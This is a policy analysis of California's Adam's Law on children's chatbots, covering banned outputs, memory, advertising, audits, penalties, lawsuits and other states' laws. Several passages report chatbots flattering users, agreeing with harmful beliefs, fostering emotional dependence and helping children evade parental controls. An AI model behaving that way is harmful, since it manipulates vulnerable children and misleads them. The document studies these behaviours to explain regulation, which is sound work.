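### What a chatbot must not write to a child

The June bills listed ten kinds of output that operators had to prevent, and the enacted law lists fourteen. Both lists include encouraging self-harm, drug use, disordered eating or violence. Both also cover attempts to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical product, and discouraging a child from taking breaks or confiding in a suitable adult. A chatbot may not ask for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going, or claim to be human or conscious.

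The August amendments added rules on chatbot behaviors that can make a child emotionally dependent. An operator must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child, claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming to be capable of emotion. The operator must also try to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to get around parental controls or hide how much they use it.

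The law's rules on romance go well beyond the ballot measure that OpenAI backed in January. In July, the committee's staff suggested that the bill's authors bring it closer to a New York bill and clearly prohibit simulated intimacy, affection or friendship. They followed the suggestion in part. A chatbot can still be warm to a lonely child, and nothing in the list stops it from calling itself a friend, but it may not suggest that its bond with the child helps it understand the child better than others do.

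Flattery was harder to define. The June bills prohibited "excessively sycophantic" replies. They defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires mainly to increase engagement, and considered it excessive if it was likely to impair the user's judgment. The enacted law instead prohibits "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Someone can judge that by reading the conversation, without knowing why the chatbot was designed as it was.

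The new wording also leaves out another form of sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with people when it should not. The committee cited a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than human answers did. If a teenager writes that all her classmates secretly despise her and the chatbot calmly agrees, it validates a harmful belief without praising or flattering anyone. The June definition might have covered that reply if the agreement kept her talking, but the enacted one probably doesn't, unless the reply breaks another rule on the list.

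The standard for the whole list also became less strict. The June bills required "measures that prevent" the listed outputs, which a court could have read as requiring complete success. Like AB 1064, that wording might have pushed cautious operators to exclude children. The enacted law requires "reasonable measures to prevent" the outputs. The drawback is that a child can receive a prohibited reply from a company that has complied with the law.

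Sexual content is the only subject on which the new list may protect children less than SB 243 does. SB 243 requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Adam's Law repeals this provision and refers instead to "obscene matter" and sexual abuse material. American law defines obscenity narrowly, so much explicit material falls outside it. TechNet had warned the committee that the two laws used meaningfully different standards, and legislators removed the conflict by dropping the broader standard.

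They also clarified that the list does not prevent a chatbot from giving a child age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying or other unsafe circumstances. Without this clarification, a cautious company might have made its chatbot refuse to discuss these subjects even when a child needed an answer.

### Advertising and personal data

The June bills would have kept product advertising out of children's chats, but the enacted law allows it with limits. An operator may choose ads based on a child's age, approximate location, device, and any interest in goods or services the child expresses during the session. It must label the ads and may not use this information to build a profile of the child. A 14-year-old who asks which face wash works best could see an ad for one. If she only writes that she hates her skin, the operator may not use that remark to target her, because she hasn't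 expressed interest in a product.

The law still bans advertising based on a child's activity across other companies' sites and services, which OpenAI's ballot measure also prohibited. The final text therefore moved back toward the ballot measure on advertising, but it remained stricter on data sales. The law prohibits selling any personal information gathered through the chatbot, while the measure would have let a company sell a child's data with a parent's consent.

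The June bills prohibited using a child's personal information for any purpose they did not expressly authorize, and the Chamber of Commerce pointed out that they authorized none. Read literally, the rule would have barred a chatbot from using a child's question even to answer it. The enacted law permits uses that are necessary to provide or maintain a service the child has requested, to protect safety and security, or to comply with the law and defend legal claims.

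The law does not mention training AI models on children's conversations, which the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked legislators to ban. The word "necessary" in the law makes it difficult for a company to argue that it needs such training to maintain its service, since it can train a model on other data.

### Memory

Legislators rewrote the rule on memory almost completely. The June bills had treated deleting a child's data and using earlier conversations as a single matter. By default, a chatbot would have run in "ephemeral mode", in which the operator had to permanently delete a child's conversations, logs and inputs within 48 hours. A parent could instead consent to persistent conversational memory, which would let the chatbot use information or analysis from earlier conversations in later ones.

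A company can store last week's chat so that a student can reread an explanation, without letting the chatbot draw on it in this week's replies. Deletion protects privacy better, because nobody can leak, sell or misuse a deleted record. But it would also have erased the student's notes and, in the worst cases, the evidence. The Raine family's lawyers quote from months of stored conversations with ChatGPT, most of which would have been deleted under a 48-hour rule by the time Adam died.

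The enacted law drops the deletion requirement. It requires persistent conversational memory to be off by default and defines it more narrowly, as a chatbot's "incorporation of prior conversations for use in future conversations". The definition excludes information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user, apply the user's preferences (including educational settings), or maintain a device's configuration.

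These exceptions apply at every age. A chatbot may remember that a 13-year-old mentioned suicide last night, or that he prefers fractions explained with diagrams. The next day, it may not bring up his argument with his best friend without a parent's permission. The line depends on what counts as "necessary" and as a "preference", and operators will be the first to interpret both words. A company could call "likes to talk about her day before bed" a preference, although the law is meant to keep chatbots from encouraging exactly that kind of habit.

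The law gives operators two further allowances for users aged 16 and 17. An operator may store these users' past conversations for them to continue later, as long as it does not use the conversations to build a lasting profile. It may also turn on persistent memory by default if it has effective guardrails against memory weakening its safety measures. The law's examples of such guardrails include keeping memory from being used to "reinforce, recall, or extend" earlier conversations on topics the operator has identified as especially risky for children, and using technical controls backed by research, such as limits on long exchanges.

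The rules on persistent memory are awkwardly drafted. One clause requires operators to disable it by default for all children, and the next bars them from providing it by default to those 16 and over "unless" the guardrails exist. The most sensible reading is that the guardrails create an exception, since the second clause would otherwise have no effect. Under the law, storing chats to continue later does not count as persistent memory for a 16-year-old, but the law doesn't specify this for a 15-year-old. A cautious operator might therefore prevent younger children from resuming old chats, even ones that seem harmless, such as a conversation about algebra.

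The guardrails address a real danger. The Oxford and London researchers whom the committee quoted describe an "echo chamber of one", a feedback loop in which a chatbot reinforces a vulnerable user's mistaken beliefs and the user's next messages lead it to reinforce them further. The chatbot's memory can carry that loop from one day to the next. The guardrails' weakness is that the operator decides which topics are risky. If a company lists suicide and eating disorders but not loneliness, its chatbot can keep returning to a teenager's loneliness for months.

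In its letter, OpenAI argued that memory helps with both learning and safety. The enacted exceptions cover most of this, since an operator can use past information for safety at any age and can keep educational settings, which partly meets the argument about learning. The law does rule out a general memory of the lives of children under 16. Learning and safety are OpenAI's strongest points, but neither shows that a 14-year-old needs a chatbot with such a memory.

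The resulting rule is looser than the June rule in every respect, as OpenAI wanted. OpenAI did not necessarily cause the change, since TechNet had also objected to the deletion default. OpenAI also did not get everything it wanted. Its letter refers to a suitable experience, including responsible uses of memory, for "teens ages 13 through 17", but the law treats 15-year-olds and 16-year-olds quite differently.

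### The same chatbot at 14 and at 17

Two sisters, aged 14 and 17, open the same general assistant in August 2027 on phones their parents have set up. Each phone sends a signal giving its user's age bracket, which is 13 to 15 for the younger sister and 16 to 17 for the older. Neither sister has linked her account to a parent's.

For most purposes the chatbot must treat them alike. It stops after an hour, and after two hours in total it stops for the day. It sends no notifications. It may not flirt with either of them, tell them that it has feelings or encourage them to depend on it. The company has no linked parent to notify if one of them appears about to harm herself, so it must offer her a direct connection to a crisis line.

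On Monday both sisters ask the chatbot for help with chemistry and mention that they have felt alone since a close friend moved away. On Tuesday it may still explain things to the younger sister in the style she chose, and may keep any information it needs for her safety. It can't carry over anything else from Monday, so she must tell it again which chapter she is studying. With her older sister, it can continue the chemistry lesson where they stopped if the company has the required guardrails. Whether it can also ask how she is coping without her friend depends on whether the company treats loneliness as a risky topic.

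A parent who linked their account could extend the time limits for both girls, allow notifications and turn on memory for the younger one. The law also requires a control that lets the parent block the 14-year-old's access to the chatbot entirely, but it requires no such control for the 17-year-old.

The distinction is harder to apply if the sisters use a browser on a library computer, because the fallback standard depends on whether a user is a minor, not on whether she is over 16. A company that knows only that the older sister is under 18 would have to treat her like the younger one or ask for more evidence of her age. OpenAI and other operators therefore have a reason to prefer apps, where the signal identifies which of the two groups a user belongs to.

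### What OpenAI has to change by July 2027

ChatGPT for Teens appeared on August 18 (Fortune, 2026), one day after the first of the bill's two August amendments, so OpenAI had designed the product before the bill reached its final form. Besides its protections, the product has study tools such as quizzes and a mode that takes students through problems step by step.

OpenAI's letter describes its features in general terms, but in enough detail to compare many of them with the law.

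| Subject | ChatGPT for Teens, according to OpenAI | What the law requires from July 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Romance and dependence | Its rules for users under 18 prohibit romantic engagement, encouraging emotional dependence, and claims to be human or sentient | The same, plus measures against excessive flattery, claims of a special relationship and claims to feel emotion |
| Crisis response | Parents can receive notifications in high-risk situations | Notice to a linked parent or a direct crisis-line connection, and preservation of certain records |
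| Time | Break reminders, Quiet Hours and Study Hours | Reminders, and default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day |
| Notifications | Not described | Off unless a parent turns them on |
| Memory | "Integral" to the product | Off by default under 16; allowed by default at 16 and 17 only with guardrails |

OpenAI's written rules on harmful content and emotional dependence already come close to what the law requires. Making a model follow those rules in a conversation that lasts for months is harder than writing them, and compliance will depend on the measures OpenAI takes as well as the rules it publishes.

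Teenagers will probably notice the time limits more than any other change. A break reminder lets a user carry on, but the law requires the session to end. OpenAI says nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or productivity. Some of them will now run out of time in the middle of an assignment, and their parents will need to link accounts if they want longer sessions. That could help OpenAI persuade more families to use its parental controls, which the law requires it to promote anyway.

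Memory will require a bigger change to the product. The parental controls OpenAI announced in September 2025 let parents switch off memory and chat history for a teenager, according to the committee's analysis. The law instead requires memory to be off for users under 16 until a parent switches it on. This matters because many parents never change a default setting, and some teenagers will have no linked parent. OpenAI could keep the safety and study functions under the law's exceptions, but it would have to separate them from everything else ChatGPT retains about a child. It can leave memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if it builds the guardrails.

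The memory default for users aged 13 to 15 conflicts more clearly with the product OpenAI had just launched than any other provision the company may want to revisit.

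## How audits, penalties and lawsuits work, and how they were narrowed

If OpenAI or another operator breaks these rules, public prosecutors can seek penalties, and an injured child's family can sue over some violations. Legislators kept the penalty amounts from the June bill, but they made audits less frequent, took most audit oversight away from the attorney general, and limited both families' grounds for suing and the damages they can seek.

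### Risk assessments before release

From July 1, 2027, an operator that allows child users must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The enacted text in GovBuddy defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it performs. The assessment must summarize the results of any evaluation for each of the four covered harms. Physical, financial and psychological harm count only if they were reasonably foreseeable, and psychological harm must also be severe for "a reasonable child". An intrusion on privacy must be "highly offensive", and discrimination must be illegal.

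The operator must also describe its methods, cite the research and public benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run) it consulted, and describe any child safety experts who helped it. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no other tests. This requirement is useful because a benchmark made up of single questions reveals little about how a chatbot behaves after months of conversation with a lonely teenager.

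The June bill was stricter, requiring a yearly assessment that covered the likelihood of each harm, differences between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities and data from actual use, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition called yearly assessments of each product overly prescriptive. Legislators dropped the yearly schedule and the list of topics.

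An operator that has assessed its chatbot never has to do so again unless it substantially changes the chatbot, even if children come to harm in ways nobody predicted. A chatbot already on the market in July 2027 needs no assessment until its next substantial modification. This makes little difference for ChatGPT, which OpenAI updates often, but it could matter for a small companion app that changes little. GovBuddy's summary of the law still mentions yearly assessments, which the enacted text does not require.

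The duty to act on the results is also narrower. An operator must take reasonable measures against any risk "identified in the risk assessment", so an operator that does a careless assessment and finds few risks has little it must act on. Audits are supposed to catch careless assessments, but many operators will not need an audit until 2032.

The Chamber's coalition accepted three of the four definitions as familiar legal standards but lost its argument against the "reasonable child" test. The test can also help operators, since they may leave out harm that only an unusually fragile child would suffer. In a small change that went against the industry, the enacted law covers harms "caused" by a chatbot, whereas the June bill said "proximately caused", a legal phrase that excludes remote consequences.

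### Audits, and why AB 1405 matters

Legislators changed almost every part of the audit system after June.

| Subject | June 25 bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| First audit | 180 days after the attorney general adopted rules, which were due by January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029, or before release for chatbots launched later |
| Frequency | Every year | Every two years, and before any substantial modification that the operator's own assessment finds riskier for children |
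| Rules for auditors | Set by the attorney general | Set by a separate law, AB 1405 |
| What the attorney general receives | The full report | A summary, and the full report only "for cause" |
| What researchers receive | Anonymized audit data, and reports under confidentiality agreements | Nothing beyond what the public sees |
| What the public sees | A yearly report by the attorney general | A high-level summary on the operator's website |
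| Smaller companies | Included | Exempt until 2032 if their revenue in the previous year was under $500 million |

The first audits may come only about six months later than under the June bill, but companies will then face half as many regular audits. Industry supported less frequent audits, and Oakland Privacy, a group from outside industry, had also suggested a two-year cycle.

Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, 21814, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's law on companies that audit AI systems. Newsom signed AB 1405 on September 9, together with SB 813, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178 of the year's statutes. Like most California laws, it takes effect on the following January 1, although its main duties start two years later. The version of section 21814 written to work alongside AB 1405 therefore applies.

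The discarded version had its own rules on auditors' independence and would have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 requires only a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed its rules. The official digest at the top of Adam's Law still describes the perjury requirement, so anyone who reads only the digest may wrongly think the audits carry a criminal sanction.

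AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own work or having an interest in the company that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit. The people doing the audit may not seek a job at the company until it ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait a year after the audit before taking a job there. Auditors may not retaliate against employees who report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from its register for violations.

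Licensed accountants can satisfy many of these requirements by following their profession's existing standards. The California Society of Certified Public Accountants had asked for something similar in July, when it told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that its members' work already included auditing AI. The committee's staff had suggested aligning the bill's audits with AB 1405 and SB 813.

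The first round of audits has a timing problem that the discarded version would have avoided. Existing chatbots must be audited by January 1, 2029, the day auditors must be registered and the state starts issuing registration numbers. But AB 1405's independence rules apply to registered auditors. If OpenAI has ChatGPT audited in the autumn of 2028, Adam's Law's definition of the audit still requires an "independent third-party auditor", but neither law explains what independence means for an auditor who hasn't registered.

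The audits are mainly reviews of documents and procedures. The auditor reports whether the operator has policies and controls that satisfy Adam's Law and whether it follows them. The report must document the tests of whether the operator's safety measures work, but the law does not require the auditor to test the chatbot directly. An operator can forbid the auditor to copy material or take notes and can insist that documents stay on its premises. AB 1405 offers some protection by requiring the auditor to disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. The audits are stricter in one respect than those in Illinois's frontier safety law, because they measure a company against duties in the statute rather than the company's own promises.

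### The attorney general's smaller role

Under the June bill, California's attorney general would have written the rules for audits, received every report and published yearly findings. Under the enacted law, the company writes a summary of the report and has 30 business days to send it to the attorney general. A company officer must attest that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. If the attorney general asks for the full report, the company can redact trade secrets and personal information. The report stays confidential, but the attorney general may use it to enforce the law.

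The law doesn't define "for cause", the standard for requesting the full audit report. The best evidence of a violation may be in that report, which the attorney general hasn't seen. But the summary must cover the auditor's findings on any material departure from the law's requirements. If the audit found such a departure, an accurate summary would give the attorney general good cause to request the full report. Complaints from the public could also provide cause, and the attorney general must set up a way to receive them by January 1, 2028.

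Some of these cuts may have had more to do with the state budget than with lobbying. In May, the Senate Appropriations Committee expected "significant" one-time costs for writing the regulations and "major" yearly costs for the public report, and both requirements were later cut. Industry groups wanted the same result for other reasons. The Chamber's coalition argued that the legislature should define the role of audits itself, and TechNet objected to giving the government confidential compliance information.

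The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, Bennett's organization, had supported the bill partly because the attorney general would develop auditing standards. The state can still add professional standards under AB 1405, but that power belongs to the Government Operations Agency, which does not enforce Adam's Law.

### Civil penalties

The attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county attorneys can sue an operator for any violation of Adam's Law. A court can impose penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one.

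If an operator negligently left push notifications on for 10,000 children whose parents never allowed them, the maximum penalty would be $5,000 per child, or $50 million. If the operator did it intentionally, the maximum would be $150 million. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the smaller penalty would be a tenth of that revenue. A judge can impose much less, but the maximum for a negligent violation reaches $1 million with only 200 children affected. That is the most Illinois can impose for a first violation of its frontier safety law.

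Legislators kept the dollar amounts but didn't explain in the law how to count repeated failures. An operator must periodically remind children that they are talking to an AI system, and the Chamber's coalition complained that each missed reminder would be a separate violation. If a court agreed, an operator that negligently missed 30 reminders for each of those 10,000 children could face up to $1.5 billion. If the court treated each child's missed reminders as one violation, the maximum would stay at $50 million.

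They did drop punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and can far exceed the harm done. The June bill let prosecutors seek them in addition to civil penalties, and the Chamber's coalition objected that prosecutors could do so without proving that any child had been harmed. The objection was reasonable because civil penalties already punish defendants.

Under Adam's Law, only the attorney general can now ask a court to order an operator to change its conduct. The June bill gave every public prosecutor that power. A district attorney could probably get such an order under California's Unfair Competition Law instead, which allows lawsuits over unlawful business practices, because Adam's Law bars only private parties from suing that way.

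Local prosecutors also have a financial reason to bring cases, since their offices keep the penalties they win. But they have no easy way to learn about violations, because the audit summaries go to the attorney general. The June bill would have let the attorney general share the full reports with local prosecutors.

### What a family can sue over

The private right of action changed more than the civil penalties. The June bill let a child who suffered actual harm from any violation sue for compensation and punitive damages. By the final vote, after amendments made in the week when Altman reportedly tried to reach Newsom, families could sue over only five groups of duties:

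- the crisis protocol;
- usage reminders and other safeguards for children;
- default settings and parental controls;
- notices that the chatbot is AI;
- reasonable measures against prohibited outputs.

Families cannot sue under Adam's Law over a missing risk assessment or audit, the sale of a child's data, or an operator's failure to preserve conversations after a child's death. Only public prosecutors can enforce these duties. This makes some sense for risk assessments and audits, since a missing document rarely injures anyone by itself, but less for preserved conversations, which a bereaved family may need as evidence.

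Leaving age assurance out of the right to sue could matter most. Suppose an operator carelessly classifies a 15-year-old as an adult, and its chatbot then encourages her to starve herself. Her family couldn't sue over the failed age check. They would have to argue that the operator broke its duty to prevent harmful outputs to children, and the operator would answer that it had no reason to think she was a child.

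A family must also show that the violation caused actual harm. The law sets a threshold for two kinds of harm but not for physical injury.

Adam's Law allows private suits over financial harm only when it exceeds $1,000 per child. If a chatbot pressures a boy into spending $600 on virtual gifts to keep their relationship going, his parents can't sue under the law for that loss. The threshold also blocks large group claims over small sums. If 50,000 children lost $40 each, none would qualify, even though their losses would total $2 million. Families might have tried to recover such sums under the Unfair Competition Law, so legislators barred private suits under that law for violations of Adam's Law. A prosecutor could still seek penalties for all 50,000 children, but the money would go to the government, not the families.

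Emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". Adam's Law doesn't define the phrase, but California courts generally use it for distress that an ordinary, reasonable person would be unable to cope with. A girl who develops panic attacks and stops going to school would have a strong claim. A boy who becomes attached to a chatbot and gradually drops his friends, but still gets good grades and insists he is happy, probably would not. Yet several of the new rules on outputs are meant to prevent that kind of dependence. Lawyers will disagree about how an adult standard applies to a 12-year-old.

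A family that meets these conditions can recover actual damages, such as the cost of treatment, and reasonable attorney's fees. It can also ask for a court order against the operator. The fees matter because few families could otherwise afford to sue over a $5,000 harm. But without punitive damages, a large operator risks less in each case, and lawyers have less reason to take difficult ones. Families could still request punitive damages under a clause that allows "any other relief the court deems proper", but they would have trouble persuading a judge because legislators removed those damages from the bill.

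SB 243 is better for plaintiffs with small claims. It sets minimum damages of $1,000 per violation, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*, so a plaintiff who proves some injury doesn't have to prove how much it was worth. Adam's Law reduces the overlap between the two laws by repealing SB 243's special duties toward known minors, so the minimum will no longer apply to those duties. It will still apply to SB 243's suicide protocol, so a family whose child was not referred to a crisis service could sue under both laws, as TechNet had warned.

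### Claims under other laws

The limits on private lawsuits apply only to claims under Adam's Law. Section 21817 makes the law's duties and remedies "cumulative" to those in other laws, so they add to existing claims. Families can still sue for negligence, defective design or wrongful death, as the Raines have done.

This matters most when a child dies. Adam's Law lets parents sue on behalf of a child for harm to the child, but it doesn't compensate them for losing a son or daughter. That is the purpose of a wrongful death claim, to which the $1,000 minimum and the list of five duties don't apply. Punitive damages also remain possible in some other lawsuits under California's general rules, though plaintiffs must meet a high standard of proof.

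Adam's Law could make those lawsuits easier to win. California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety statute and caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. A family might use this rule to argue that the operator's failed age check was negligent. The operator would object that legislators deliberately kept families from suing over age assurance, and no court has yet decided the question.

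An operator can't defeat a claim under another law merely by showing that it complied with Adam's Law, although a jury might treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. By contrast, the Illinois bill SB 3444 would have protected compliant developers from liability. Adam's Law is also better for families in this respect than OpenAI's ballot measure, which critics expected to block some lawsuits under other laws. Section 21818 gives operators only a narrow protection, which is that Adam's Law never requires them to violate federal law.

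### Which companies gain from the changes

Small operators gained the most from the changes to audits, because they are exempt from them until 2032, which addresses startups' complaint about cost. They still have to assess risks, set protective defaults and prevent harmful outputs, and they face the same penalties per child as OpenAI.

The exemption depends on a company's revenue, not on how many children use its chatbot or what they use it for. The committee's analysis names Replika, Character.AI and Nomi as products explicitly marketed with personas for needs such as friendship, romance or therapy. Companies that make such products are much smaller than OpenAI or Google, and those below the threshold could admit teenagers without an outside audit until 2032. ChatGPT would fall under the audit rules from the start, even when children use it for homework. A threshold based on the number of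 child users would have matched the risk better, though small companies would have found it harder to plan for.

Large companies gained lower costs and more confidentiality. They can cover a set of comparable chatbots with one audit and reuse an audit done for another law if its scope is substantially similar. They can also keep the full report from the attorney general unless the attorney general has cause to ask for it. But they have to pay for audits, while their smaller competitors are exempt. This doesn't fit the theory that OpenAI supports regulation mainly to burden its rivals.

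The narrower right to sue helps every operator that admits children, but companies with many young users and enough money to attract lawsuits, such as OpenAI, benefit most. The bar on claims under the Unfair Competition Law is especially valuable to OpenAI because small losses across a very large number of accounts could otherwise add up to an expensive case. A startup with 2,000 teenage users benefits from the same rule but was much less likely to face such a case.

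In its ballot measure, OpenAI had accepted stricter audits than the legislature required. The cuts to the audit rules save the company money, but its public position doesn't suggest that it insisted on them. The limits on lawsuits are closer to what OpenAI had proposed, since its measure left enforcement entirely to the attorney general, but the law it endorsed still lets families sue it.

The lawyers Eichen and Leong describe Adam's Law as "substantially expanding" California's requirements, which is accurate compared with SB 243. The legislators who wrote it called it the most comprehensive set of protections in the country for children who use chatbots, according to the California State Senate. Both descriptions are consistent with the cuts made in August. California still requires far more of operators than it did in 2025. But a family with a modest loss will usually depend on a prosecutor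 to act, and that prosecutor will have less information about the operator than the June bill would have provided.

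## What it means for chatbot rules in other states

Forlini wrote that Adam's Law could set a national standard for chatbot rules, as O'Leary had also predicted. Seven weeks after Newsom signed Adam's Law, New York enacted a law on children's chatbots that works quite differently and starts restricting products six months sooner.

A state law can become a national standard without Congress in two ways. Companies can apply it everywhere because a separate version of their product for one state costs too much, or other legislatures can copy its text. Companies will probably apply parts of Adam's Law nationwide, mostly those that match OpenAI's existing rules. The text is hard to copy, and other states have so far chosen different rules.

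### Which rules companies may apply everywhere

The rules on what a chatbot may write to a child will probably have the most effect outside California. A company that trains its model not to flirt with a 14-year-old or claim to have feelings would gain little from a second version that does both for children in Ohio, and it might have to defend that version before a jury. OpenAI already has such rules for teenagers. O'Leary writes that ChatGPT for Teens automatically includes anyone OpenAI's system estimates to be under 18, and doesn't say that this applies only in California.

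Risk assessments also have effects beyond California, because the company assesses the same chatbot that people in other states use. If OpenAI learned that long conversations weaken ChatGPT's safeguards, it would struggle to fix the problem only for Californians. Audits will matter less elsewhere, because auditors check compliance with California's statute and the first reports are not due until 2029.

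Default settings are much easier to limit to California. Time limits, notifications and memory are account settings, and a company that knows roughly where a user lives can set them differently in each state. Time limits reduce how much teenagers use the product, so a company has a commercial reason to leave a 15-year-old in Nevada with only a break reminder. OpenAI has a similar reason to keep memory on for younger teenagers outside California. The largest changes Adam's Law requires in ChatGPT are to time limits and memory, and OpenAI can make both for Californians alone.

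A company can't extend every part of Adam's Law to other states by choosing to follow it there. Even if OpenAI followed every rule in Texas, a Texan family couldn't sue under the law, and the Texas attorney general wouldn't receive the audit summaries.

Companies can easily exclude children nationwide, and Anthropic already does. If smaller companies decide that complying with California's law would cost more than their teenage customers are worth, they may adopt age limits across the country instead of making their chatbots safer.

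### Why the text is hard to copy

SB 1119 relies on three other California laws: AB 1043 for the age signal, the 2024 social media law for users without a signal, and AB 1405 for the rules on auditors. A state that copied SB 1119 word for word may not have the systems it refers to, so its legislature would need to copy those laws too or write its own rules on ages and auditors. The list of prohibited outputs doesn't depend on those laws, so another state could easily copy it into a bill.

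Cost may also deter legislators. The Colorado General Assembly (2026) expected the state's chatbot law to cost the state nothing, according to its fiscal note. California's appropriations committee had predicted significant costs for an earlier version of SB 1119, which gave the attorney general more work. The August cuts made the law cheaper to copy, but a state that wanted independent audits would still have to pay someone to supervise the auditors.

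California has influenced other states mainly through its older chatbot law, SB 243. Sean Camacho, a sponsor of Colorado's bill, told The Colorado Sun that the bill incorporated parts of earlier laws in California, Maine and New York. SB 243's wording has also spread. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its "anthropomorphic features" and its ability to sustain a relationship over many interactions. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found similar limits in most of the 12 state laws it compared.

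States seem most likely to copy short rules that include a number. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted chatbot laws in August, 11 of which set a three-hour interval for reminding users that they are talking to AI or should take a break. California and New York had both used that interval in 2025. The reminder rule can be written in one sentence, whereas the audit provisions of Adam's Law need a second statute to work.

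### What other states require

Tobey and colleagues identified four kinds of duty that recur in the 12 laws: telling users that the chatbot is AI, protecting minors, responding to suicidal users, and keeping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. The list doesn't include risk assessments or independent audits. Most of the laws protect minors only once the company knows, or has reason to know, the user's age.

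Adam's Law is stricter than that, and New York's law, S9051B, is even stricter about when protection begins. The table compares the two with Colorado's and Oregon's laws.

| | California (SB 1119) | New York (S9051B) | Colorado (HB 1263) | Oregon (SB 1546) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2027 for age checks; July 1 for most duties | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | 2027 |
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Nearly all that give ongoing, adaptive answers, apart from narrow business tools | Public services that primarily simulate human conversation | Those with humanlike features that sustain a relationship |
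| When protection of minors begins | After an age check, or for all users if the company does not check | Before any age check, since the limits also cover users of unknown age | When the company knows a user is a minor; it must estimate ages | When the company knows or has reason to know |
| Limits on outputs | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of output | A ban on 12 categories of features | Technically feasible measures against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence | Reasonable measures against sexual content and manipulation |
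| Independent audit | Every two years | None | None, but a yearly report on the crisis protocol | None |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, and families over some duties | Attorney general | Attorney general, in an earlier version of the bill | Includes people harmed by a violation |

Most of the Colorado entries come from *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the law the governor signed on May 29. The enforcement entry comes from an earlier bill text, which set a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation. Adam's Law allows up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation.

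IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate* describes Washington's limits on chatbots mimicking a romantic partner or asking a child for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. Adam's Law prohibits much the same conduct, but Washington acted first. Washington's law goes further in one way, by requiring companies to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age.

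Oregon requires more than California when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. The company must provide "additional intervention" and use clinical expertise to decide what that should be. Adam's Law lets a company respond to an imminent threat by connecting the child to a crisis line, and has no equivalent rule for a child who ignores the connection. The issue is important in the Raine case because OpenAI's defense relies on ChatGPT's many referrals of Adam Raine to crisis resources. Under a rule like Oregon's, the company's response after the first few referrals would also matter.

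Utah has done less. Its enacted law, HB 452, covers only mental health chatbots, so it offers little protection to a teenager who uses a general assistant for companionship. A broader bill, HB 438, failed to advance in 2026.

### New York's bans

New York defines the chatbots it covers more broadly than California does. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes a definition that covers any generative AI system that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The law exempts chatbots offered solely for internal business use. It also exempts those offered solely for customer service, or solely for research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot discuss anything else, so a research assistant that can talk about a breakup is covered.

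The law firm Fox Rothschild points out that New York effectively makes companies check ages. A company may offer the restricted features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor, and it must provide more than one method.

The restricted features cover a good deal of ordinary conversation. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that a chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child. It also may not use flattery or encourage secrecy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who helps keep the chatbot tracker, told Levy that several categories are broadly worded or undefined. For example, if a 12-year-old asks whether her poem is any good and the chatbot answers "I love the second verse," the reply contains an opinion, a compliment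 and a hint of emotion, and the company can't be sure whether New York would object.

CCIA (2026) warned in its comments that the bill would "effectively eliminate" AI tutoring that adapts to a pupil, along with creative writing and some special education tools. The trade group wanted the law to protect only children under 13. Its tutoring argument seems overstated, because an AI tutor can adapt to a pupil's mistakes in algebra without pretending to be her friend. The point about creative writing is harder to dismiss, since a chatbot that voices a grieving character does simulate emotion.

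Neither New York's chatbot law nor California's is stricter in every respect. New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The New York State Senate's bill text defines a "responsible party" to include individuals who control a company's compliance, so the state may be able to pursue executives personally. But California gives families a right to sue, while New York relies on its attorney general and has no equivalent of California's audits.

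### Where the laws conflict

Two laws conflict if a company cannot obey one without breaking the other. Most differences between these laws are not conflicts, because a company can satisfy both by following the stricter rule. For example, New York wants companies to have several methods of checking age, at least one of which must not rely on government identification, and a company can do that while starting with the signal from the user's device, as California wants. Eichen and Leong also expect, based on draft regulations in California and Colorado, that largely the same methods of estimating age will satisfy both states.

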